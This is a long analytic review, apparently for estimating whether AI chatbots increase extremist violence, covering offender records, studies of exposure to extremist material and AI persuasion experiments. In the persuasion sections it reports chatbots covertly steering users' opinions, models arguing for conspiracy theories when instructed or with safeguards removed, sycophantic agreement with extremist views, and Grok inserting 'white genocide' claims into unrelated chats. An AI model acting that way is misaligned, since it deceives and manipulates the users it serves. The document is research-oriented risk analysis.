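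Deaths differ more than completion rates do. Mostly offline attackers killed 370 people and mostly online attackers killed seven. Hamid and Ariza calculate that the mostly offline group was 18 times more lethal, but that ratio mostly reflects a few very large attacks, such as those in Paris in November 2015, which killed 130 people. It also averages deaths over everyone in each group, including people the police stopped. Among those who completed an attack, mostly offline attackers killed about 5.4 people each and mostly online attackers 0.8, a ratio of seven to one. Only nine mostly online attackers completed an attack, so a single mass-casualty attack could reverse that ratio.

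Another eight people are in a separate category, "online asocial radicalisation", for those who saw propaganda but had no known contact with other extremists. All eight completed their attacks, and none killed anyone. The researchers used this category only when the authorities had publicly described someone that way, and an isolated person who quietly gave up would never appear in the data, so these cases do not show that isolated people always succeed. They are still a reason not to apply the 12 per cent completion rate to isolated people.

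### American records

*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) studied 231 people who had acted for or in support of Islamic State since 2012. Ninety-two per cent had used the internet to contact like-minded people or to learn about or plan what they did. People who interacted with other extremists online had about a third of the odds of success of those who didn't, and people who learned or planned online had about a fifth.

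These figures can't show how much to reduce an estimate of attacks, because success covered much more than attacks. Only 29 per cent of the sample had plotted an attack, while about half had travelled or tried to travel to join Islamic State. Travellers counted as successful if they reached its territory, and people who sent money counted as successful if the plot they funded succeeded.

The records may also exaggerate the link. American court files often describe a defendant's messages and searches in detail. Most of those who reached Syria or Iraq never faced charges, so much less is known about them, and coders treated a behaviour as absent if no source mentioned it. Internet use was therefore easier to find among people who failed. Whittaker acknowledges that the sources are uneven and left out the 21 people about whom almost nothing was known, which only partly solves the problem.

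Figures from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, seem to contradict the British pattern. As Hamid and Ariza summarise them, 16.9 per cent of American extremists in 2011–16 had radicalised primarily online, but 52 per cent of the 226 who planned or completed an attack had radicalised online. On that reading, online radicalisation was about three times as common in that group as among extremists in general. Hamid and Ariza could not explain why the 52 per cent figure was higher than their own 18 per cent.

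The 16.9 and 52 per cent figures probably don't measure the same thing. Herath and Whittaker report in *Online Radicalisation* that the START study covered 478 extremists. Even if all of them belonged to the later years, 16.9 per cent would be only 81 people, whereas 52 per cent of the 226 attackers is 118. If those attackers come from the same sample, the higher figure must include people for whom the internet was one influence among several. Under that broad definition, 52 per cent is unremarkable, since primarily online and hybrid cases together make up 60 per cent of the British attackers.

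### What "online" means in these records

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to divide extremists into online and offline groups. Gill and colleagues, who examined 223 terrorists in Britain, suggested that online and offline radicalisation might be a "false dichotomy", because plotters regularly act both online and offline. Those who learned online were also more likely to have met other extremists in person. Whittaker found the same in the American data, where people in an online network had almost seven times the odds of also belonging to an offline one. When Herath and Whittaker sorted the same 231 people by their behaviour, they found four patterns and very few people who relied only on the internet or never used it.

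Kenyon and colleagues reply that their most recent cases contradict this, because primarily online pathways had become the most common. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gill and Whittaker counted what people did, including their preparations, while Kenyon and colleagues sorted people by what had influenced them. A man who took all his ideas from the internet and then walked around the streets looking for a target would have been active both online and offline, but would still have radicalised primarily online.

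In *Rethinking Online Radicalization*, Whittaker (2022) calls online radicalisation a redundant concept. He describes a group in Minnesota who spent hours watching Islamic State videos together and passed their devices around to recommend more. There is no good answer to whether the videos or the friends radicalised them. He also suggests that some kinds of online communication may differ more from each other than from talking face to face. An estimate of the harm from chatbots still needs categories, but Whittaker is right that "online" is too broad to be a useful one.

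"Online" describes how an influence reached someone, and the influence was often another person. Hamid and Ariza defined "mostly online" radicalisation as contact with like-minded people or guidance from a recruiter over the internet. They put people who had only seen propaganda in a separate "asocial" category, which contains 2 per cent of their cases. In the American sample, more than four-fifths interacted with other extremists online, and 29 per cent looked for approval from a religious authority. The British definition of "primarily online" also includes people who talked to other extremists over the internet.

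Most of these online plotters also had people to talk to, so their poor record doesn't show that videos and posts have little effect on their own. It also doesn't show how a private conversation with a chatbot would compare, because the offender records end in 2020 or 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Younger plotters

According to CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Islamic State-related plots involving minors have become notably more frequent since 2022, and the average age of Islamist attackers and plotters in Germany has fallen.

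In the older records, Hamid and Ariza found that 38 per cent of minors had radicalised mostly online, compared with 15 per cent of adults, although family members had recruited half of the minors who radicalised offline. Minors made up 12 per cent of the sample. If they had made up half, and nothing else had changed, about 27 per cent of attackers would have radicalised mostly online, instead of 18 per cent.

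That calculation doesn't show whether today's teenagers complete more or fewer attacks than the online plotters of 2016. Whittaker's sample doesn't either, because it includes only three people under 18, as American courts seal most juvenile cases. Until researchers code newer cases by pathway, a completion rate from the 2010s is weak evidence about today's plotters, who are younger and may plot differently.

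### The discount the records support

The British and international records agree fairly well on completed attacks. The table shows the rate at which online plotters completed an attack, as a fraction of the rate for offline plotters.

| Comparison | Online | Offline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon and colleagues, all plots | 18% | 58% | 0.3 |
| The same, without offline vandalism and unarmed assault | 18% | 43% | 0.4 |
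| Hamid and Ariza, all attackers | 12% | 29% | 0.4 |
| Hamid and Ariza, lone attackers | 18% | 60% | 0.3 |

A factor of 0.3 to 0.4 is reasonable for comparing online plotters with offline ones. Most estimates, however, will start from a completion rate for all attackers, which already includes the online ones. That rate was about 36 per cent in the British data and 28 per cent in the international data, so the factor to apply to it is 0.4 to 0.5. The true value could easily lie outside either range, because the online rates are based on three people in one study and nine in the other.

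The discount applies only after someone has become an attacker. Suppose, to use an invented number, that chatbots led ten more people in Britain to plot attacks. There would be between three and four completed attacks at the average completion rate and about two at the primarily online rate, but ten additional plots either way. The most useful outcome to measure for chatbots includes foiled attacks, and these records support no discount for that outcome, because a discount would treat police success as a lack of danger.

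The discount should probably be larger for deaths than for completed attacks, but a factor of 18 based on seven deaths is too unstable to use. The records don't justify discounting the number of people who become attackers, because the gap between 16 and 51 per cent depends heavily on which offences bring people into the sample.

Even the discount for completed attacks may not carry over to chatbots. It describes people whose influences came mainly through the internet. A chatbot user may also have extremist friends, and would then resemble the hybrid group, which had the highest ratings for intent. The discount also depends on why online plots fail. In the British study, the police or security services stopped all 14 uncompleted plots that were primarily online, and Kenyon and colleagues think the plotters' online activity gave them away. If people who confide in a chatbot post less in public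 and message fewer undercover officers, they may complete a larger share of their plots than the online plotters in these records did.

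## What exposure to extremist material does by itself

Offender records leave out everyone who saw extremist material and didn't offend, so they can't show whether the material made any difference to those who did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a million adults, that 200,000 of them have watched extremist videos, and that ten have attacked somebody.

| | Attacked | Did not attack |
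|---|---|---|
| Watched the videos | 8 | 199,992 |
| Did not watch them | 2 | 799,998 |

Offender records contain only the "Attacked" column, where eight of the ten attackers had watched the videos, which looks like strong evidence against the videos. Both columns together show that one viewer in 25,000 attacked, compared with one non-viewer in 400,000, so viewers were 16 times as likely to attack. But if 800,000 people had watched the videos, the rate would be one in 100,000 for viewers and non-viewers alike, and the same eight attackers would be no evidence against the videos.

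Even the full table would not show that the videos caused any attacks. The eight viewers may have already supported violence and gone looking for videos that matched their views. This is selection rather than influence, where the material changes the person who sees it. Or something else, such as low self-control, may lead people both to watch the videos and to become violent.

### Chance exposure and active seeking

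Few researchers have studied people outside the "Attacked" column. VOX-Pol's *Empirical Studies of Online Radicalisation* notes that a strict review in 2017 found only 18 studies that used data to examine the radicalisation process, and presumably fewer that examined it online. Hassan and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on online extremist content and found that people who actively looked for violent extremist material seemed to be at higher risk of political violence than people who came across it passively.

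*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) is a larger review. It covers 53 studies, four experimental and 49 observational, and rates most of them as low quality. Of the observational studies, 45 can't establish whether the exposure or the radical views came first.

The four experiments compared people who saw something that might radicalise them with people who saw something neutral. On average, a single exposure increased radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect may be zero. But only one experiment used propaganda, a six-minute Islamic State video. The others used news stories, political messages or clips from action films and protest coverage, so the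 result is weak evidence that propaganda is harmless.

In the observational studies, time spent online barely correlated with radical attitudes (0.05). Exposure to radical content correlated more strongly, and it made little difference whether people came across the content (0.24) or looked for it (0.22). For radical behaviour, the correlation was 0.23 when people came across the content and 0.28 when they looked for it, which is close to the 0.30 for peers in the earlier review.

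The figure of 0.23 is not a firm estimate. Half of the results behind it measured general social media use, and the correlation falls to 0.17 without them. It was also lower in studies comparing terrorists with other people (0.13) than in studies of self-reported political violence (0.32). These differences are uncertain because there are only four results in total, but they give no reason to expect a stronger link for terrorism than for lesser violence.

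Many more people come across extremist material by chance than search for it. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of 1,495 people in the UK. Thirty-nine per cent had accidentally come across online content that supported violence for political, religious or social goals, while 14 per cent had searched for it. The researchers sorted people into six groups by the kinds of exposure they reported, and compared the groups' radical intentions on a scale from 1 to 7.

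| Pattern of exposure | Average radical intentions |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.76 |
| Some chance exposure, little seeking | 2.13 |
| Much chance exposure, little seeking | 2.38 |
| Some of both | 2.84 |
| Much chance exposure, some seeking | 2.87 |
| Much of both | 4.20 |

Among people who did little seeking, those with much chance exposure did not differ reliably from those with some. People with much chance exposure who also did some seeking scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who did little. The group with much of both scored about two standard deviations above the group with almost no exposure, although its average was only just past the middle of the scale. The scale also sets a fairly low bar, since one item is about joining a protest that might turn violent.

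Schumann and colleagues treat seeking out extremist material as a sign that someone is already committed to violence, and don't claim that it causes the commitment. They also cite a Belgian survey that controlled for other risk factors. In it, people who sought extremist material more often were four times as likely to have committed political violence against a person, and people who came across it more often were twice as likely.

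Some of the doubling may also reflect selection rather than influence, because people choose their friends, hobbies and online groups, and these affect what they come across by chance. Someone whose friends post extremist videos differs from other people in more ways than the videos he sees.

### Natural experiments on hate crime

Researchers can't ethically show propaganda for months to people who might act on it. Some economists have instead looked for events that made social media more widely used in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to extremism.

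Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used the history of VKontakte (VK), the Russian equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006 as a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Friends and relatives of Durov's fellow students joined early, so VK spread faster in the cities those students came from. Cities that send many students to a leading university may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers accounted for how many students each city had sent several years before and after Durov's time. The remaining differences between cities are close to random.

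The study covered 625 cities and counted the victims of hate crimes from 2007 to 2015. In the cities where a nationalist party had done best in 2003, before VK existed, 10 per cent more VK use led to about 22 per cent more hate crime, but it had no effect where the party had done worst. There was no consistent effect on average across all the cities, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out a large one. In 2004–06, before VK could have mattered, the researchers found no significant increase in hate crime even in the most nationalist cities.

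VK also seems to have changed opinions. In 2018, the researchers surveyed people in 124 cities with a method that lets them reveal an opinion without openly admitting to it. They estimate that 10 per cent more VK use increased the share of people who felt "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities" by 9.5 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but selection can't easily explain it, because people's opinions didn't determine how many of Durov's fellow students came from their city.

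VK's effect was particularly strong for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that part of it came from like-minded people finding each other there. A chatbot doesn't introduce its users to one another, so it would not have that part of the effect. But ethnic hate crimes by a single perpetrator also increased in the more nationalist cities.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) followed 4,466 German municipalities week by week from January 2015 to February 2017. It measured how heated the subject of refugees was each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, an anti-immigration party. In weeks with more of these posts, anti-refugee incidents increased most in places where many people were active on that page, and the party's share of the local vote didn't explain the difference.

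Places with many active users might still differ from other places in some way that nobody measured, so Müller and Schwarz studied eight large Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. Both kinds of outage removed the link between heated weeks and extra incidents in places with many users.

The result for internet outages is based on very little data. There were 3,335 incidents in the whole study, so at the average rate, the 313 municipality-weeks with outages would contain only about two. There were only eight Facebook outages, although each affected the whole country, which had about 30 incidents a week. Two-thirds of all incidents were damage to property, but the link with heated weeks also appeared for arson and assaults, which are closer to the outcome that matters for this estimate.

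Bursztyn and colleagues object that the German results may reflect only the timing of attacks. People who were going to attack refugees anyway may have done so in weeks when there was more hatred on Facebook, in which case Facebook would have added no attacks over the year as a whole.

A later German law that required large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours offers a partial answer, because it made a lasting change. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) found that anti-refugee incidents then decreased in places with many far-right Facebook followers, relative to other places. A change in the timing of incidents can't easily explain a lasting decrease. The study also found that refugee-related tweets by far-right users became only 4 per cent less toxic, so either small changes in content have a considerable effect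 on incidents or the law also worked in some other way.

### Recommendation algorithms

Social media algorithms choose much of what people see, and if they often led ordinary users to extremist material, selection would be a weaker explanation for who sees it. Researchers who tested YouTube's recommendations found routes from ordinary videos to extremist ones, but few people seem to take them. According to research summarised in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026), most viewers of extremist videos go to them directly or follow links from other sites. Viewing is also concentrated among people who already feel strong resentment about race or gender.

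These findings show who watches extremist videos, but not how the videos affect them. Experiments can measure such effects, though the best recent one concerns ordinary politics. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to see either posts chosen by the algorithm or the newest posts first for about seven weeks in 2023, according to Nature Asia. Those who saw the algorithm's choices used X more and moved towards more conservative positions.

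Earlier experiments, including some with Meta, had found little change when people switched their algorithm off. But the algorithm may already have shaped those people's views. If an influence lasts after exposure ends, studies of what happens when exposure stops, as in the German outages, will miss part of the effect.

### Selection or influence

The review *Terrorism and the internet* reports that most researchers see the internet much more as a facilitator or catalyst of radicalisation than as a driving cause. This distinction matters less for an estimate of uplift than it might seem. If a man already hated refugees but would not have set fire to their hostel without the posts he read, the posts added an attack, regardless of what caused his hatred.

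Selection explains much of the link between exposure and extremism. Resentful people watch most of the extremist videos, and people who look for violent material are more willing to support violence than people who only come across it. But the material could still influence the people who seek it out. Research on violent media suggests that aggressive people prefer violent material, which then reinforces their aggression. Wolfowicz and colleagues think extremist content may work similarly.

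The small average effect in the experiments doesn't rule this out either. Suppose that 2 per cent of participants were already inclined to violence, and that a video moved only them, by half a standard deviation. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, which is far too small for those experiments to detect.

The natural experiments are the best evidence that exposure has an effect, mainly on people already inclined towards extremist views. In Russia, the social network VK increased hate crime where nationalism was already strong, and in Germany hate crime increased where many people were active on an anti-immigration page. Both studies compare places, so they can't show that the offenders already held these views, though this seems likely. They also measure hate crime, which is far more common than terrorism and often takes less preparation.

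### What this means for chatbots

A chatbot mostly responds to what the user brings up, so most exposure through a chatbot is closer to seeking out material than to finding it by chance. It differs somewhat from searching for a particular video, because the user chooses the question but not the answer. For example, someone who asks why rents keep going up could be told that a minority is to blame without having looked for that claim.

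If exposure is linked to violence only because people already inclined to it seek out extremist material, a chatbot that confirms their beliefs adds almost no violence. Chat logs would still look alarming, because attackers would be much more common among people who had asked about extremist ideas than among other users. This is the same pattern as in the invented table, and it would be equally weak evidence of cause.

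If exposure affects only people already inclined towards extremism, it would affect a small share of users, but the effect on each of them could be much larger than on a typical participant in an experiment. The estimate would then need an effect measured on people like them, because the average across all participants would understate it.

Even if exposure has a real effect, not all of it would be uplift from chatbots, because there are already plenty of extremist forums, channels and videos. VK, by contrast, was the first large social network in Russia. None of these studies measured how much more a chatbot's answer changes someone than the forum post they would otherwise have read. Zero is a reasonable lower limit for that difference, but the Russian and German results are a reason to set the central estimate above zero.

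## How to discount results from chatbot persuasion experiments

In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot can shift a political opinion by more than 0.3 standard deviations (SD), whereas a single exposure to the videos and news stories in earlier studies moved radical attitudes by an average of 0.08 SD. But most of the chatbot experiments concern ordinary politics, and the participants are paid volunteers talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Anyone using these results to estimate extremist violence has to adjust for each of these differences separately, because each matters for some users and not for others.

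### What the experiments measure

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model argued for a position the researchers had set, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 8.3 points when the model's only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can", and by 10.6 points when it was told to supply facts and evidence.

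These figures are averages, so a shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. The second case would probably be more dangerous, so anyone estimating violence needs to know how the shift was spread across participants.

Tailoring arguments to a participant's background and views added less than one point. Supplying more information had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

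Newer models can persuade better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made a model write messages as short as a person's and at a person's speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

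These experiments therefore measure how much a large number of arguments can change someone's opinion. They provide little evidence about approval or loyalty, which may matter more to a person considering violence.

### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories deal with beliefs closer to extremism. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to argue to some participants that the theory was true.

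GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale in its standard version and by 14 with its safeguards removed. Three newer models had larger effects: 16 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 21 for Grok 4 and 23 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced its effect to about five points. Some effect remained because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present.

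A small group of participants changed their beliefs much more than the averages suggest. When GPT-4o argued for a theory with its safeguards removed, 7 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points towards believing it. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about extremists. The participants were unsure about their theory, so the results may not apply to people who are already convinced. The researchers also had the false claims corrected straight afterwards, which brought belief below its starting level. This was ethical, but it means nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

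The chatbots also had instructions to mislead. Chatbots in everyday use usually have no such instructions, although a user can ask one to argue a case, and a sycophantic chatbot may do so unasked. An estimate therefore needs a separate figure for how often chatbots take the extremist side. The ISD test can't provide this figure, because researchers wrote the prompts. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude also show how much the choice of model matters.

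### Everyday use

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that technology this persuasive should have visible effects by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but finds no evidence of them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

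A person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments test only whether people accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would receive it, using an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1 per cent wrote the chatbot more than one message.

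The best evidence on everyday use is from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

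Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On whether to pay every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion won over about 1 person in 100, compared with about 21 in 100 for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

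The mentions were also weak. The chatbot had instructions to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues separated the two causes by estimating the effect on the people who were reached. The secret instructions raised the share of participants who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on each of them was 0.034 SD divided by 0.51, or about 0.068 SD. Rare openings therefore explain a factor of two, and weak mentions explain the remaining factor of about five.

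Some of that weakness is probably due to fading. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time of the final survey. Among people whose last opening came less than 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. The comparison is rough because these people may have differed from the rest, but it suggests that the tenfold gap combines a factor of two for rare openings, another factor of two for fading, and about two and a half for brief mentions. Applying the tenfold discount and then a separate one for fading would count some of the fading twice.

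A chatbot may also be less persuasive when it hides its intent, though this would not apply to one that simply agrees with the user, which has nothing to hide. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found in a shopping experiment that 55.5 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted it openly, but only 40.7 per cent did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

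### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Openings for political persuasion are rare on commercial chatbots too. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and only 3 per cent of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The share depends heavily on what counts as politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 5.75 per cent for one week in September 2026, but that figure also includes public policy and social issues.

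These are shares of conversations, and the share of users who ever discuss politics must be larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics two or three times a year at the lower rate and about 30 times at the higher one. But users differ widely, and a few probably account for many of the political conversations. The figures also don't show how many people bring up extremist ideas, which is the number required for the estimate.

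### Does the tenfold discount apply to extremism?

A person who brings a grievance to a chatbot has already given it an opening to persuade them. The chatbot can discuss the grievance for an hour instead of adding two sentences to an answer about household budgets. Of the reasons why covert persuasion was weak, only the fading of its effects still applies. The estimate already counts only people who have relevant conversations, so discounting it again for rare openings would be double counting.

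On the other hand, people with a grievance may be harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. Their own results are less clear. The open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with stronger views, but this depended on the method of analysis, and covert persuasion worked about equally well on people with strong and weak views. In any case, a strong opinion about basic income is very different from years of commitment to an extremist cause.

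The chatbots in that trial also argued against the participants' views. A chatbot that agrees with an extremist doesn't have to overcome any resistance, although it may be unable to strengthen a belief already near its maximum. Its effect on belief would then be small even if it made the person more willing to act.

The tenfold discount fits attempts to steer users who haven't raised the subject. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. For users who bring up extremist ideas themselves, the effect of an open conversation is a better starting point. It should be reduced somewhat for firm beliefs, but no experiment shows by how much.

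A survey by Chen and colleagues gives another possible discount, but it doesn't fit someone who types out a grievance and waits for a reply either. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect found in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The guesses ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. But the question was about video advertisements, which viewers often ignore, while someone writing to a chatbot about a grievance is paying attention.

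### How long the effects last

If someone acts months after a conversation, the effect by then may be far smaller than the one measured immediately afterwards. The table shows how much of the original effect remained in four follow-ups.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, preliminary trial | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
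| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with debaters | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the preliminary trial, a chatbot presented social media favourably. The experiment by Chen and colleagues concerned education benefits for undocumented immigrants, and how much of its effect lasted depends on the measure. Averaged across three questions, 57 per cent of the effect remained at the follow-up. On the question about college fees alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so less than 40 per cent of the effect remained.

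The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. In the long follow-up, which most people answered about ten months later, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. Almost nothing would have been left if only 40 per cent of the remaining effect had survived each month. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the lasting effect is small but probably real.

None of these figures measures the effect of repeated conversations on the same subject. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation about it a month, each adds ten points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated change survives until the next. The total would be 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and would level off just below 17. Later conversations might add less because the arguments are familiar, or more because the user has come to trust the chatbot. The eight-week trial found no clear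 sign that the effect grew over time, but the mentions were too brief and infrequent to show what repeated long conversations would do.

Fading also matters less when a person acts soon after the conversation. If someone who already has a weapon asks a chatbot for approval in the evening and attacks the next morning, the effect only has to last overnight.

### What the user would have read instead

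Most of these experiments compare a persuasive conversation with an unrelated one, but measuring uplift requires comparing the persuasive conversation with what the person would otherwise have read or heard.

Hackenburg and colleagues made one such comparison in their 2025 study, where some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. The conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. If a conversation moves someone by ten points, it adds only about three points to what they would have moved after reading a similar text.

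The extra effect can be even smaller. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the immigration policy moved opinions by 0.349 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot moved them by 0.363. The chatbot used a model from 2024, and newer models might do better. The researchers chose the video because it had worked well before, but extremists also choose and share their most effective videos.

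The control group in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* read information cards that favoured one side, so all the study's effects compare a chatbot with one-sided text. The effects differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results on ordinary politics to extremism. The study also found that a model's use of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded, so counting harmful replies is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

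For users who would otherwise have read or watched similar material, it is reasonable to multiply the measured effect by a factor between zero and a third. This discount doesn't apply to users who would never have come across such material.

### From attitudes to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to estimate a change in behaviour by multiplying the measured change in attitudes by a small fraction, even though most people with radical opinions never act on them.

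The two experiments included 14,779 people in the UK. Chatbots tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and facial recognition, while others talked to a chatbot about something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. People the chatbots tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who had the neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

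Attitudes changed much less. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve and people sign once their support passes a certain level, that shift would add at most six signatures per 100 people. The actual increase was about three times as large. The conversations must therefore have led people to sign in some way other than by increasing their support.

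The chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures. With so few cases, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the second is wider. The two effects may still be related, but these results don't support using one to predict the other.

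Attitudes changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had. A discount that starts from attitude change would therefore miss the effect on people who already agree and need only encouragement to act. For extremism, these are the people closest to violence, so the estimate treats encouragement separately.

We can't estimate the size of that effect from the petition results, because signing a petition is so unlike attacking someone. Signing is legal and takes a minute, and participants could do it as soon as the conversation ended. An attack can end in prison or death, and it usually takes preparation, which gives the attacker time to change their mind. A chatbot would also have to overcome most people's strong moral objections to hurting others, whereas few people object to signing a petition they agree with.

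Other results suggest that chatbots have less influence on behaviour that takes more effort or carries social risk. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money by clicking up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions. In the conspiracy experiments, the three models that raised belief by 16 to 23 points increased the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

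Donations are a partial exception. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI led people to give, on average, 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity, about three times the effect of professional fundraisers. When the researchers asked for another donation about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect.

These results can't support an estimate such as "a hundredth of the petition effect". A chatbot might have no effect on violence, or it might slightly raise the risk among a few people who are already close to committing it. No ethical experiment could test this directly, so evidence about encouragement has to come from cases in which other people encouraged attackers.

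### Choosing the discounts

In the table, a lower factor means a larger discount. Multiplying all the factors together would make the estimate far too low. For example, factors of 0.1 for everyday use, 0.14 for fading and 0.3 for alternative material would reduce a ten-point effect to 0.04 points. But the first factor already includes some fading, and it applies to people who never raised the subject. An estimate should use only the discounts that fit the users it covers.

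| Reason for the discount | Factor | Source | Users it fits | Users it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings are rare | 0.5 | Velez and colleagues | Those whom a chatbot tries to steer unprompted | Those who raise the subject themselves |
| Mentions are brief and partly faded | 0.2 | Velez and colleagues | Those whom a chatbot tries to steer unprompted | Those who discuss a grievance at length |
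| People ignore the message | 0.14 (guesses from 0.01 to 0.6) | Chen and colleagues | Viewers of advertisements | Those who start the conversation |
| The effect fades within about a month | 0.4–0.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), Chen and colleagues, Velez and colleagues | Those who have one conversation and drop the subject | Those who keep returning to it or act within days |
| The effect fades over 5–10 months | 0.14 | Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with debaters | Those who have one conversation and drop the subject | Those who keep returning to it or act within days |
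| Similar material is available elsewhere | 0–0.3 | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), Chen and colleagues | Those who would have found it anyway | Those who would never have seen it |
| The chatbot won't argue for the extremist side | Depends on the model | Costello and colleagues | Users of models that refuse or argue back | Users of models that comply |
| Firm beliefs are hard to change | Not measured | Velez and colleagues | Those whose beliefs the chatbot opposes | Those who already agree and need only encouragement |
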